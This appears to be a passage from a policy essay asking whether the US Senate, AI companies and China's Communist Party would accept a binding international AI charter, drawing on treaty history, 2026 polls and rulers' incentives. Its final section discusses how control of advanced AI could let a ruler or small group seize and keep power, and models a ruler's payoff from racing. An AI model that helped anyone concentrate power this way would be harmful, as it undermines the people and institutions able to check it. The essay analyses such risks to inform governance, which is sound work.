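Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Those 34 could come from the 17 smallest states, which have about 7 percent of the country's people.

The Senate used this power against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton signed in 1996 and the Senate rejected on 13 October 1999. Only 48 senators, including four Republicans, voted for it, 19 short of the number needed, while 51 voted against and one voted "present". Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests, and that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing. The country had already stopped testing in 1992, so senators were refusing to promise other countries something it was already doing, and a charter would require them to give up far more.

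The Senate has also approved arms treaties. It approved the 1963 test ban 80 to 19, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and New START 71 to 26 in 2010, with 13 Republicans in favour. Neither treaty put an outside authority above the United States.

The next Congress, which meets in January 2027, will be more Democratic. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) puts the party at 54 or more Senate seats and about 255 House seats after the November elections. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) counts allied independents among the 54 and lists two more seats as undecided on 4 November. Even if every Democratic and independent senator supported a charter, it would need 11 to 13 Republican votes, about as many as New START received but far more than the test ban did.

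Democrats also can't approve a treaty that Trump never sends them. Republicans might trust a charter more if Trump had negotiated it, just as Nixon's anti-communist record made it easier for him to visit Mao's China. But a smaller deal could do more for him politically. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen points out that farm trade is easier to settle than AI and chips, and that progress on it could help Trump in agricultural states after the Republicans' losses.

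A president could avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by asking both houses to pass an ordinary law, as Nixon did for the 1972 agreement limiting missiles. Most laws still need 60 Senate votes to end debate. A president could also sign an executive agreement alone, but a successor could cancel it just as easily, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. China would be foolish to close its frontier programme in return for a promise that might last only until the next American election.

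### What do Americans want?

Recent polls show that Americans are worried about AI and want more control over it. In an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

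Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the poll question. On 10 September, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. Eight days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, offered four choices for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down.

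Americans also want both safety and competition. An Egyptian report on the same poll, Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, adds that 81 percent prioritized safety over staying ahead, while 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) made voters choose between the two in April, and most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Many may think the United States has no lead. In a June survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans were three times as likely to call China more advanced in AI as to call the United States more advanced.

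None of these questions was about an authority that could overrule the US government. A University of Maryland survey came closer. In it, 74 percent of Americans favoured working toward a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, and support hardly differed between the two parties. Respondents had first read arguments on both sides, which makes the result more convincing. But banning one kind of weapon is much easier to support than letting an AI decide what American companies may build.

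Opponents of a charter would question whether China would obey it. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. After respondents considered the threat of China leading in AI, the share who wanted the United States to develop the technology as fast as possible rose 14 points, though only to 33 percent.

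Opponents could also turn the public's wish for human control against a charter, so its supporters would do well to emphasise the off switch. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that more than four in five voters want a guaranteed off switch, though the institute campaigns for regulation.

Public support might not be enough. In a 1999 poll, about four in five Americans supported the nuclear test ban treaty that the Senate rejected a few months later. Few voters choose a senator because of a treaty, so senators could oppose it at little risk to their careers. Voters might care more about an AI treaty if many people lost their jobs to AI, but voters angry about jobs might want help for workers much more than an international authority.

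### What would the companies accept?

The Los Angeles Times notes that leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slower pace so that regulation can catch up. This could be sincere and also good business. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, but if they all slow down, they keep roughly the same positions. Unlike American law, a charter could also slow down their Chinese competitors.

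A charter would take away AI companies' final say over what they build, and their investors have paid for larger models. If the chartered AI sold services to fund payments to its members, it would also compete with these companies. Chip makers would lose sales under almost any limit on training. These companies would probably prefer rules they help to write. The executives who reached an agreement with Trump in September accepted independent evaluations and regular meetings on best practice, according to Sada El-Balad, but the measures are voluntary and add no binding federal rules.

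If the industry did oppose a charter, the two-thirds rule would let it block approval by persuading only 34 senators, and data centres bring investment and tax revenue to many states. Companies' support might help a charter less than their opposition would hurt it, since 74 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Who has to approve in Beijing?

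In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally approves important treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders make the decision. Because so few people decide, China could accept a charter quickly if Xi wanted one. He or his successor could also abandon it quickly, since no independent court or legislature could stop them.

The Party's principles are a bigger obstacle than the vote. Its constitution puts it in charge of every area of Chinese life, including the government and the armed forces. Mao wrote in 1938 that the Party must command the gun and never be commanded by it. A Party official could easily object on the same grounds to an AI that issued binding orders to Beijing.

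Chinese leaders also have a historical reason to dislike foreign control. From the 1850s, foreigners held the senior posts in China's customs service, and the Party still teaches the period's "unequal treaties" as a national humiliation. A leader who let an international AI make binding decisions about Chinese data centres would give any rival in the Party an obvious line of attack.

China has nevertheless accepted binding rulings from outsiders when it wanted something in return. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 to secure access to foreign markets, and it scrapped its export quotas on rare earths after losing a case there in 2014. But when an international tribunal rejected many of its claims in the South China Sea in 2016, the Chinese foreign ministry declared the ruling "null and void". Beijing would probably treat superintelligence more like territory than trade, because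 it affects the country's security and the Party's hold on power.

The Party can at least overcome opposition from companies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. A Chinese AI company that disliked a charter would have far less power to block it than an American company would.

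### What would the ruler lose?

The people who negotiate a charter may have more to lose than their countries do. Rulers today depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, whoever controlled it would need far fewer people to cooperate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people could use AI to seize and keep complete control of a country before superintelligence exists. A charter that stopped the most capable national projects would take that opportunity away.

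Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to a country but 2 to its ruler, because winning would also make the ruler impossible to remove. In the first minimum-share example, a ruler with a 60 percent chance of winning would value the race at 0.8 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.96. Having all the control under a chartered AI would be worth only 0.95. The ruler would therefore refuse any share, although the country would gain by accepting 51 percent.

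Trump and Xi may not be equally tempted, because Trump's term may end before anyone builds such a system, while Xi could still be in power, since China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018. A charter would matter most once they were no longer in charge, but both seem to prefer personal understandings to institutions. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries were "never going to have a problem" while both men stayed in power.

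Rulers might sign to protect themselves. A president could fear that a general or the head of an AI company would take control first, and a Party leader could fear the same of a rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the United States might now agree to stop any small group from seizing the government, but that those who stand to gain will resist more strongly as it becomes clearer who they are.

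Members of Congress have particular reason to act early, because a president with superintelligence might no longer need them. They could end up more willing than the president to accept a charter, the reverse of what happened with the test ban, but they can't make a president sign one.
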